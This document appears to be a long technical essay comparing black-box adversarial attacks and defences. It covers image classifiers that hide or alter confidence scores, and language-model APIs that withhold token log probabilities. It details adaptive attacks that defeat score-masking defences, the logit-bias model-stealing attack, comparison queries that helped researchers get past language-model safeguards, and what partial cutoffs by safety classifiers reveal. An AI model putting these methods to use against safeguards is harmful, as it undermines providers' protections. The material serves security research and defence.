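The 2018 figures of 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million without are still useful because one team measured both on the same model, under the same limit on the size of the change. But the 2.7 million figure comes from an early and very inefficient label-only method. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported that an attacker using only labels needed tens of thousands of queries to find a barely visible change that produced a chosen ImageNet class. They used a different model and measured changes differently, so the two results don't give an exact ratio, but the number of extra queries needed without scores had clearly fallen a lot.

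The 2.7 million is not directly comparable with DPAttack's 36, because Ilyas and colleagues needed one particular wrong class out of 999, while DPAttack could stop at any of them. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on a chosen class as inherently harder and leave them to future work. *GuidedRay* (2026) presents a label-only method for such attacks.

Liu and colleagues didn't run an attack with scores under the same conditions, so their results give only an upper limit on how many queries the scores would have saved. If an attacker with labels alone typically succeeds in 36 queries, scores can save at most that many on a typical photograph, or about nine cents at Clarifai's 2018 price.

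### When the extra queries matter

Hiding scores helps most when queries are tightly limited. Google allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the median search by Ilyas and colleagues would take about six minutes with scores and 25 hours with labels alone. At one query per minute, the limit in OWASP's example, it would take eight days with scores and five years with labels alone, though an attacker who needs only 36 queries would still finish in 36 minutes.

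Fees work the same way. Far more people would pay nine cents to have one photograph misclassified than would pay $6,480. Long searches are also easier to notice. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), who designed a detector for runs of similar pictures in *Blacklight*, expected an attack to take between 1,000 and 1 million queries, far more than the typical search now needs.

An attacker also needs more queries to keep the change to an image small or to get one particular wrong label. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reducing the typical change from 0.057 to 0.007 took 20 times as many queries. The wine seller may not need such a small change, since buyers will accept a slightly grainy photograph. Someone altering a medical scan that a specialist will study closely has less room for visible changes.

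The model's robustness may matter more than any of these factors. Liu and colleagues tested an ImageNet model trained on adversarial inputs. With up to 1,000 queries, the better of two DPAttack versions fooled this model on about half of the photographs and the ordinary ResNet-50 on 97.5%. The two models had different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference. Against a similarly trained classifier of handwritten digits, HopSkipJump succeeded only 11% of the time after 50,000 queries, even though it could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. An attack with full access to that classifier succeeded 7.4% of the time.

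Defensive distillation hides only signals that label-only attacks don't use, so it failed against them, as it had against attacks prepared on a copy of the model. HopSkipJump fooled a distilled digit classifier 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, again with changes of up to 0.3.

An attacker with good substitute models may need to query the live service only a few times per image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports changing Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91% of photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each, by using 20 other models to prepare the altered images.

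### Why the label has to stay

Removing scores also affects honest customers. A company that sends photographs classified with less than 70% confidence to a human reviewer couldn't pick them out from labels alone. It would have to review everything, review a random sample, or trust the labels. Customers who only want their holiday pictures sorted wouldn't be affected.

Removing the labels as well would defeat the purpose of a service such as a photo app, which has to show its tags. Chen and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the model returns "unknown" when its confidence is low. This puts a band of uncertain pictures between the classes, which may make it harder for label-only attacks to find a useful boundary. Whether it would stop the wine seller depends on what the marketplace does with "unknown" listings. If it publishes them, the seller only has to reach the edge of the band,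 which is closer than the vase class. If it blocks them until a person has checked them, honest sellers with dark or blurry photographs have to wait.

As long as the service returns a label, an attacker can check the finished photograph with a single upload, whether it took 36 queries to make or 2.7 million.

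## Defences that alter the scores they return

Some services have to return scores because their customers use them, for example to send photographs below 70% confidence to a human reviewer. Researchers have designed defences for these services that change the scores to mislead an attacker's search.

An attacker searching with scores typically keeps a change only if it lowers the returned margin below that of the best picture so far. Some attacks first estimate a direction from many small trial changes, but they rely on the same comparison. These defences exploit the fact that the comparison works only if a lower returned margin means a lower true margin.

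### Rounding

Rounding hides small improvements, as it did in the marketplace example, so an attacker who keeps only visible ones discards useful changes.

An attacker can get around rounding by treating each rounding threshold as a boundary. If scores are rounded to one decimal place, the output switches from 0.6 to 0.5 when the true score falls below 0.55. The attacker can find that point by binary search, then search along the threshold as label-only attacks search along the boundary between two classes. A rounded score is in effect a label with more possible values, so rounding can't protect a model better than returning the label alone.

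### Random noise and averaging

Suppose a change to an adversarial input lowers the true margin by 0.01, and the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every margin it returns. An attacker who queries the input once before the change and once after it will pick the better version only about 53% of the time. If noise makes one reading very low, it can also mislead the attacker for a long time, because later improvements look worse by comparison.

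The attacker can query each version n times and compare the averages. The standard error of the difference is then 0.1 × √(2/n). For the difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the attacker needs

n = 8 × 0.1² / 0.01² = 800

queries per version, or 1,600 for one comparison. Larger changes are much cheaper to detect. A change that lowers the margin by 0.05, like the seller's in the marketplace example, needs only 32 queries per version. Honest users, who usually send a photograph once, get a single noisy score.

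An operator can prevent this averaging by fixing the noise for each picture, for example by computing it from the picture and a secret key. The same picture then always gets the same altered score, and 800 identical uploads reveal no more than one. But the attacker can change one pixel by a single brightness step, which barely affects the true score but produces new noise. Averaging over 800 nearly identical pictures then works about as well as averaging over identical ones did before. The operator could give similar pictures similar noise, but then the noise would largely cancel when the attacker compared two of them. Looking for runs of nearly identical uploads may be a better option.

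*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested averaging against several random defences. The paper's own defence multiplies all of a model's logits by the same random positive number. Logits are the raw values that the model computes for each class and then converts into scores that add up to 1. If two logits differ by 1, one class's score is about 2.7 times the other's, which is roughly the ratio between wine bottle and vase in the original marketplace photograph. Multiplying the logits changes the scores but never their order, so the label stays the same.

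The table shows how often Square Attack, which changes random square patches of a picture, fooled a ResNet-18 classifier. The researchers used 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed the attack 1,000 steps and changes of up to 0.05 per colour value.

| Defence | One query per step | Average of ten queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the picture | 56.8% | 82.7% |
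| Noise added inside the model | 58.9% | 71.6% |
| Noise added to the logits | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Logits multiplied by 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| Logits multiplied by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

Averaging helped the attacker against every defence, but the success rate stayed lowest against the two versions of random scaling. Adding noise to the picture reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the amount, because noise sometimes changes the label. Random scaling did not reduce accuracy but made the confidence scores less reliable.

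An attacker who sees randomly scaled logits could do better than averaging by tracking the gap between the first and second logits divided by the gap between the first and third. If the top three logits are 4, 3 and 1, the gaps are 1 and 3, and the ratio is one third. If the service multiplies every logit by 7, the gaps become 7 and 21, but the ratio is still one third. The ratio falls to zero when the top two classes tie, so the attacker can follow it instead of the margin. The defence would work better if the service returned only rounded probabilities, since large multipliers push those to 0 and 1.

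### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Random noise makes comparisons unreliable, but a defence can also make them consistently wrong. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence, AAA, that reverses the direction in which the margin changes over short intervals. When a change to the input brings the attack closer to success, the returned margin rises, so the attacker discards the change.

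AAA divides the possible margins, measured in logits, into intervals of length τ, which Chen and colleagues set to 6. Let m be the true margin and k the number of whole intervals below it. The linear version aims to return

r = (2k + 1)τ − m

For a true margin m between 0 and 6, this is 6 − m, so a picture with a margin of 5 gets 1, and an improved version with a margin of 4 gets 2.

The linear version has sudden jumps between intervals, which could give the defence away. A second version uses a smooth wave. With c as the middle of the interval, it aims to return

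r = m − 0.7τ × sin(π(1 − 2(m − c)/τ))

This margin falls, rises and falls again within each interval, so it misleads the attacker only in the middle part.

AAA also tries to keep the model calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. It first works out a calibrated confidence by dividing all the logits by a number tuned on other pictures. It then adjusts the logits in up to 100 small steps to minimise

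|returned margin − r| + 5 × |returned confidence − calibrated confidence|

Chen and colleagues tested the linear version on a CIFAR-10 model with changes of up to 8/255. After Square Attack made 2,500 queries per picture, the undefended model classified 0.09% of pictures correctly, while the defended model classified 80.59% correctly. Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94.8%, and the average calibration error fell from 3.52% to 2.46%. On an ImageNet model, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 9.25% to 62.51%.

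Scores can be well calibrated on average and still be far from the originals individually. A logit margin of 5 makes the top class about 150 times as likely as the runner-up. If the service returns a margin of 1 instead, the top class's confidence is at most 73%, whatever the original margin was. A customer who reviews every picture scoring below 70% might then have to review many clear ones.

### Reversing direction

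An attacker can exploit the linear version by keeping the changes that seem to raise the margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy under attack fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. The wave version stayed above 76% in the same kind of test, so they recommended it against attackers who adapt. But these tests allowed only 100 queries per picture.

Two groups later broke the wave version with nearly the same method. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, pointed out that any smooth stretch of the curve can mislead an attacker who seeks lower margins or one who seeks higher margins, but never both. Their attack seeks lower margins until 23 steps in a row bring no improvement, then seeks higher ones, and keeps switching direction each time it gets stuck. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet model, this cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

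Dashtbani and colleagues' version, the Pendulum attack, raised Square Attack's success rate against the wave version of AAA from 45.80% to 81.42% on CIFAR-10. A test that stopped at 100 queries would have missed nearly all of this increase. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries, compared with 115 before, so AAA still slows down an attacker who knows how to beat it.

### The Dashed Line Defense

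Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers in both directions. It also divides the margins into intervals of length τ, but cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between two formulas. Let b be the bottom of the interval, d = m − b the distance of the true margin above it, and h a number between 0 and 1. The service returns

- upper formula: b + hτ + (1 − h)d
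- lower formula: b + hτ − hd

A better picture gets a lower margin, as it should, in strips that use the upper formula, but a higher margin in strips that use the lower one. The main tests used τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide. The table shows the margins these settings produce, next to the targets of the two AAA versions.

| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
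| 4.9 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
| 4.7 | 1.30 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 4.6 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 5.02 |
| 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3.1 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.50 | 5.70 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 2.60 | 2.15 |

Suppose an attacker starts at a true margin of 4.9 and tries a change that lowers it to 4.7. The returned margin falls from 5.23 to 0.39, so the attacker keeps the change. Every better picture in the interval then returns a margin above 0.39, so the attacker rejects it. Only a single change large enough to cross the rest of the interval would end the search. An attacker who seeks higher margins instead makes progress until the picture lands in a strip with the upper formula, where higher margins lead back to the start.

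For a simplified version that picks between the formulas at random, Fu and colleagues proved a limit on how often an ordinary search can succeed. If no single change can move the margin by more than ε, and the service picks the upper formula with probability p, the chance of success is at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the chance is at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries.

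The measured success rates were much higher. The proof assumes that the picture starts with a margin of at least τ and changes in small steps, and many pictures in the tests probably didn't meet both conditions. Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per model with Square Attack, using up to 2,500 queries and changes of up to 0.05. They tried the ordinary search, the reversing search and two searches that sometimes accept a change that looks worse. The table shows the share of pictures misclassified after the ordinary search and after the most successful of the four.

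| Model and search | No defence | Noise on the picture | AAA, linear | AAA, wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50, ordinary | 98.4% | 46.7% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| WideResNet-50, best of four | 98.4% | 46.9% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 39.1% |
| RegNet-Y, ordinary | 96.9% | 46.2% | 20.1% | 38.3% | 23.6% |
| RegNet-Y, best of four | 96.9% | 46.2% | 82.5% | 58.5% | 33.7% |
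| MaxViT-T, ordinary | 84.9% | 27.0% | 8.1% | 29.5% | 9.0% |
| MaxViT-T, best of four | 84.9% | 27.0% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 18.6% |

The linear version of AAA appears to be the strongest defence against the ordinary search but the weakest once the attacker adapts. The Dashed Line Defense held up better against adaptive attackers. The search that worked best against it fooled the undefended WideResNet-50 only 41.9% of the time, so an attacker who wrongly assumed this defence was in place would succeed less often. Fu and colleagues call the result an equilibrium in which both sides play their best strategy, but this holds only among the four searches they tried, each run once.

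A stronger attack uses the formulas themselves. The lower formula only returns values up to hτ above the bottom of the interval, here 1.8, and the upper formula only returns values from that point up. The returned margin therefore shows which formula the service used, and an attacker who knows τ and h can solve that formula for the true margin. A returned 0.39 must come from the lower formula, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.39)/0.3 = 4.7. None of the four searches does this, and Fu and colleagues assume in their case for the defence that attackers can't tell the formulas apart. An operator could keep τ and h secret, but both formulas return about hτ when the true margin is close to zero, so an attacker who finds the decision boundary by halving can read hτ from the margin returned there.

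Fu and colleagues advise against using the random version in practice, because an attacker can repeat a query until two different margins appear and keep the larger, which always comes from the upper formula. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when both formulas are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because the first query returns one margin and the other takes two more queries on average to appear.

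The Dashed Line Defense never changes the label, but it can badly distort the confidence scores. If only two classes are plausible, true margins of 4.7 and 0.5 correspond to confidences of 99% and 62%. With the defence, the service would return 60% and 90% instead, so a customer would send the clear picture to a reviewer and trust the label on the doubtful one.

### The Gradient Confusion Defense

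AAA and the Dashed Line Defense change the margin without taking into account which pixels affect it. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account by using the gradient of the margin, a list of numbers showing how strongly each colour value in the picture raises or lowers the margin. Attackers try to estimate this list, or at least to find changes to the picture that agree with it.

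Let p be the model's true scores and q the scores it returns. The Gradient Confusion Defense looks for the q that minimises

(gradient of the margin in p) · (gradient of the margin in q)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The total is positive when the gradients mostly agree and negative when they mostly oppose each other. The scores in q must add up to 1, keep the same top class, and differ from p by at most 0.5 in total.

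The defence can't solve this exactly, because the gradient for q depends on the scores it is still looking for. It approximates the answer in four steps:

1. It calculates how each colour value affects each logit.
2. It uses this to work out the direction that most opposes the true gradient.
3. It searches for scores within the limit whose margin points as closely as possible in that direction.
4. It rescales the scores to add up to 1, and if another class has come out on top, it restores the original one.

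To save time on ImageNet, the defence optimises only 20 of the 1,000 scores. Javeri and colleagues estimate that it adds about 15% to the model's response time. Unlike the other two defences, it needs access to the model's internals. This also makes it harder to undo, because the alteration depends on the model itself and an attacker can't recover the true scores with a short formula.

The table shows attack success rates against a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 1,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05. SignHunter tries to work out whether each pixel should get lighter or darker. The Bandits attack estimates a direction and reuses information from earlier steps.

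| Attack | No defence | Noise on the picture | Random scaling | AAA, wave | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |

The results on ImageNet were less one-sided. With a ResNet-50, the defence cut the success rate of the Bandits attack from 87.1% to 35.7%, slightly better than AAA's 37.9%. With ViT-B/16, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%.

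In the CIFAR-10 test, successful runs of Square Attack averaged 11 queries against the Gradient Confusion Defense, compared with 112 without a defence. The defence mainly stopped long searches, and the images on which the attack still succeeded were apparently easy ones.

The reason the defence works is less clear. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the returned scores over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten pictures. The angle averaged about 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. According to their theorem, when the steps are very small, an angle of 27° makes an attacker misjudge about 15% of random changes. An attacker who moves 27° off course still covers 89% of the distance in the right direction. This error seems too small to explain a fall in the success rate from 99% to 31%, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements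 don't establish the cause.

They also tested two adaptive attacks with ViT-B/16 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Against the Gradient Confusion Defense, averaging ten queries succeeded 24.0% of the time and the Pendulum attack 30.1%. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time, so neither adaptive attack improved on it if the same limits applied. The better of the two adaptive attacks reached 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Averaging suits random scaling much better than the Gradient Confusion Defense, where it could hardly have helped because the defence has no randomness and returns the same scores for identical pictures.

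The defence keeps the label, but it altered scores more than rival defences did. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the differences between true and returned scores added up to an average of 0.58 per picture, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for random scaling. This exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because of the rescaling and restoring in the last step. Javeri and colleagues didn't report calibration.

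### The decision boundary stays in the same place

All these defences except noise always or almost always leave the model's label unchanged. The same altered pictures therefore fool the model with or without the defence, and an attacker can still see from the label when one has worked. An attacker can ignore the scores and search using only labels, or prepare pictures on a substitute model.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks, and Chen and colleagues say that AAA cannot stop label-only attacks or attacks prepared on a copy of the target model. Chen and colleagues did test AAA against one attack that trains copies of the target while querying it. After 2,500 queries, the model's accuracy was 49.63% with AAA and 0.03% without it. Against Square Attack, AAA kept accuracy at 80.59%.

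*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences that relied on gradient masking, for instance by adding randomness or a step that breaks the gradient calculation. These models looked robust because standard attacks failed against them. Fu and colleagues recount that adaptive attacks soon broke many such defences.

The 2018 paper dealt with attackers who had full access to the model and with defences that claimed to make the model itself harder to fool. AAA and its successors, by contrast, leave the model and its gradient unchanged and claim only to mislead people who see the outputs. Someone with full access could skip the step that alters the scores and attack the original model. Chen and colleagues warn that AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness, would give AAA a higher mark than it deserves, so an operator who relied on that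 test would repeat the earlier mistake.

For both kinds of defence, withstanding an attack that relies on the returned scores is little evidence of withstanding an attacker who doesn't rely on them. A fair test would let the attacker know the formula, try to undo it, average scores over slightly different pictures, and fall back on labels or a copy of the model. It would also allow thousands of queries, since 100 weren't enough to expose AAA.

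### The defenders' case

Chen and colleagues reply that real attackers don't know which defence a service uses. Finding out takes queries and human effort, and the operator can change the formula afterwards. They also point out that adversarial training, the alternative, lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.78% to 87.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.11% to 66.30% on ImageNet, and that it multiplies the computation needed for training several times. AAA needs no retraining and added about 0.15 milliseconds per picture. An operator can also add AAA to an adversarially trained model, which on CIFAR-10 raised the model's accuracy under attack from 67.44% to 80.13%.

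Their other argument, for which they had good evidence in 2022, is that label-only attacks need too many queries to be practical. They ran a label-only attack called RamBo for 2,500 queries, with a limit on the overall change to each picture, and an undefended CIFAR-10 model still classified 94.10% of pictures correctly. Under Square Attack, with the same limit on change, the model classified only 0.31% correctly.

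Label-only attacks no longer need thousands of queries when any wrong label will do, although Dashtbani and colleagues repeat that argument in 2026 and say that attacks with scores need dozens. In their own tests on an undefended ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, Square Attack, which uses scores, took 74 queries on average. DPAttack, which uses only labels, averaged 131 on the same type of model with the same limit on changes, and succeeded on 97.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries. Against random scaling, Square Attack succeeded on between 49% and 60% of pictures, even with 10,000 queries. The tests used different pictures, but an attacker facing random scaling would do better to ignore the scores.

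The defenders' argument is stronger when the attacker needs one particular wrong label, because label-only searches for a chosen class have taken tens of thousands of queries. When Chen and colleagues tested targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 2.84% within 2,500 queries, while the model with AAA stayed at 91.62%.

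## Language model services that withhold token probabilities

Language models also compute scores, but for tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of classes. A model writes text one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain about 100,000. Users normally see only the token the model picks. Some services also return the probabilities, usually as natural logarithms, which developers call log probabilities or "logprobs".

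Suppose the marketplace replaces its image classifier with a language model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a photograph shows alcohol. For the wine seller's original photograph, "Yes" has a probability of 0.998 and "No" has 0.001. After a small change to the photograph, "Yes" falls to 0.949 and "No" rises to 0.05. The model will usually still answer "Yes", but the answer the seller wants is now 50 times as likely. The gap between the two words' logits has fallen from about 6.9 to 2.9, so the seller is more than halfway to making the two answers equally likely. If the seller can see these probabilities, they can search just as they would with an image classifier's scores.

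A seller can still learn something about the withheld probabilities by uploading the same photograph many times and comparing the answers. Many services pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the altered photograph would get a "No" about once in 20 uploads. In 60 uploads, the seller would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "No", compared with 6% for the original. The same randomness makes a final check less reliable, because a photograph that gets a "No" once may get a "Yes" the next time.

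*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) lists its search method's need for a numeric score as a main limitation, and warns that a yes-or-no result might be too sparse to guide a search.

### Copying the last layer of a model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known use of token probabilities against a commercial service. The attack was meant to copy part of the model, not to fool it or get forbidden output from it.

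The attack targeted the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into one logit for each token. The length of this list, called the hidden dimension, is typically a few thousand, far less than the number of tokens. The outputs therefore reveal the hidden dimension. For example, if a model had two internal numbers and five tokens, every list of five logits would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. An attacker could build all later outputs from two independent ones, and would know that the hidden dimension was two. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent outputs stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true hidden dimension. The collected outputs also reveal the layer itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

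OpenAI's interface showed log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users add up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the original top token. If they add 20 to one token's logit and the service returns log probabilities of −0.5 for that token and −12 for the original top token, the boosted token is 11.5 ahead, so it would be 8.5 behind without the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every token's logit relative to that of the original top token.

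Recovering the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. The babbage attack took up to 40 million queries, but each was only a few tokens long, so per-token fees did little to discourage it. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers found only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. Working separately at about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension was about 4,096.

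The last layer can't produce answers on its own, so attackers can't use it as a substitute model for testing inputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic's interface had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work there.

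Developers noticed OpenAI's change at once. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that the setting still influenced which tokens the model picked but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. The developer had used the setting to limit the returned list to the tokens they cared about, and asked for a workaround.

The change meant that copying took more queries, but it did not prevent copying. Carlini and colleagues had found that an attacker with logit bias and no log probabilities could still recover each logit by adjusting the bias to find the value at which the model starts to output a given token. The same halving method works on image classifiers that return only a label. Their best version took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with the top five log probabilities.

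Attackers lost very little, because OpenAI still returned ordinary log probabilities. They may even have gained, since a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that the list now showed 20 tokens instead of five. A token with a probability of 0.001 could easily be in the top 20 but not the top five.

### Which services return probabilities in 2026

Companies have since stopped providing token probabilities for many of their newest models. The table combines developer documentation, replies on the companies' forums and one set of research tests.

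| Models | Token probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed only with reasoning turned off | November 2026 |
| Google Gemini 3.x | No | August 2026 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | August 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 | No | 2025 |

Whether OpenAI's models return log probabilities depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless this setting is "none", which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. *Using GPT-5.4* describes the same rule for that model and adds that the original GPT-5 models return an error if a request asks for log probabilities.

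Requests for log probabilities sometimes fail even where OpenAI's rules allow them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token but failed when asked for two or more alternatives. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The wine seller would need only the chosen token's probability to see "Yes" fall from 0.998 to 0.949.

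Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) and withdrew them for newer models within about a year. By the following spring, developers were reporting that log probabilities had stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and was told on Google's forum that the service was working as intended and no longer returned them for 3.x models.

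Neither company gives a reason in its statement. OpenAI's guides list log probabilities together with two settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens, which may indicate a technical conflict with reasoning. But Carlini and colleagues had warned that one of those settings, temperature, could also leak logits, so the list is also consistent with a security motive. The entry for Anthropic comes from *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which lists log probabilities as unavailable for every Claude model tested.

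When services withhold token probabilities, honest developers lose an easy way to measure confidence. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer described having to drop log probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked what else they could use to score confidence.

### Asking the model to compare

An attacker who can't get token probabilities can ask the model in words how confident it is. Zhang and colleagues first asked a model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a public model that accepts images, so that they could compare its replies with its true logits. While a search gradually changed the picture, the replies were mostly 0, 5 or 95. Like heavily rounded scores, these ratings hide small improvements.

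The model did much better when the researchers showed it two versions of a picture and asked which was less likely to contain the dog. When it wrongly preferred the new version, the two versions were nearly equal. Its more common mistake was to reject a new version that was better, but this only slowed the search.

A comparison, like a label that is either right or wrong, gives only one bit of information. But a comparison can show progress far from the decision boundary, where the label doesn't change. Square Attack normally uses scores, but only to check whether each new version of the input improves on the last. Zhang and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's answers to that question.

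The researchers tested this on 57 ImageNet photographs that every model in the study had recognised correctly. The attack could make up to 1,000 queries per photograph and change each colour value by up to 32/255, about 2.5 times the 0.05 limit used in most tests of image classifiers. It succeeded if the model answered "no" when asked whether the picture contained the original object. The table also shows pictures that they prepared on three public image models, with and without further improvement through comparisons.

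| Model | Comparisons in text | Token probabilities | Prepared on other models | Prepared, then improved by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
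| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Withholding the probabilities made the attack harder. On five of the six models where the researchers could try both methods, attacks using comparisons succeeded less often than attacks using probabilities, and on the two smaller Qwen models the difference was very large. The researchers don't explain why Llama-3.2-90B was the exception. Comparisons still worked on every model to some extent, and they were most useful for improving pictures prepared elsewhere. On Claude Opus 4, they increased the number of photographs for which those pictures succeeded from 18 to 37.

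Each photograph accounts for 1.75 percentage points because there are so few, so the gain on GPT-4o mini from 92.9% to 94.7% is a single picture. The researchers also don't report a run that kept changes at random. Some of the successes may therefore come from accumulated visible noise rather than from using the model's answers to choose changes. In one example, the model's explanation of its choice mentioned a purple square over the fish it was supposed to find, and buyers would notice the square too.

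Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way. The Qwen results support this. The largest model was the most vulnerable, and the smallest always chose the first picture, even after the researchers swapped the two. The other results are much less clear: results for the two Llama models differed by one photograph, GPT-5 mini resisted better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude Haiku 3.5 resisted less well than the larger Claude models. Capability mattered more when the attack had to make a model identify one particular wrong object. Comparisons alone never achieved this on Qwen or Llama, but they helped raise the success rate on GPT-5 mini from 70.1% to 79.0%.

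### Where a model will answer such questions

The researchers also reported that comparisons helped them get past the safeguards of several language models, though some models refused to compare the inputs. They suggest training models to refuse more of these questions and looking for long runs of similar queries. Refusing is harder with ordinary pictures, because a photographer might ask almost the same question as an attacker, such as which of two shots shows the dog more clearly.

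Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a provider's model further on their own examples, can return a similar signal. *Fun-tuning* (2025) showed with Google's Gemini that attackers can guide an attack using the reported training loss, which measures how far the model is from producing a given output.

The wine seller can't ask for comparisons on the marketplace itself, because the marketplace writes the question. The seller can only upload a photograph and see the decision, as with a separate safeguard that only blocks or allows a request. But if the marketplace runs on a model that anyone can use, the seller can ask for comparisons through the model's provider.

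## Safeguards that answer only blocked or not blocked

Anthropic and OpenAI train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help it is meant to refuse. Both companies therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate models that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. The attacker usually learns only whether the classifier blocked each attempt.

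Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic wrote a list, called a constitution, of the kinds of content it allows and forbids. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many example requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic also added harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false positives (legitimate requests wrongly flagged).

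The second classifier can stop an answer while the model is still writing it, according to Anthropic research quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. An attacker learns a little more from an answer that breaks off partway than from a plain refusal, because the cutoff shows that the request passed the first classifier and roughly where the answer became unacceptable.

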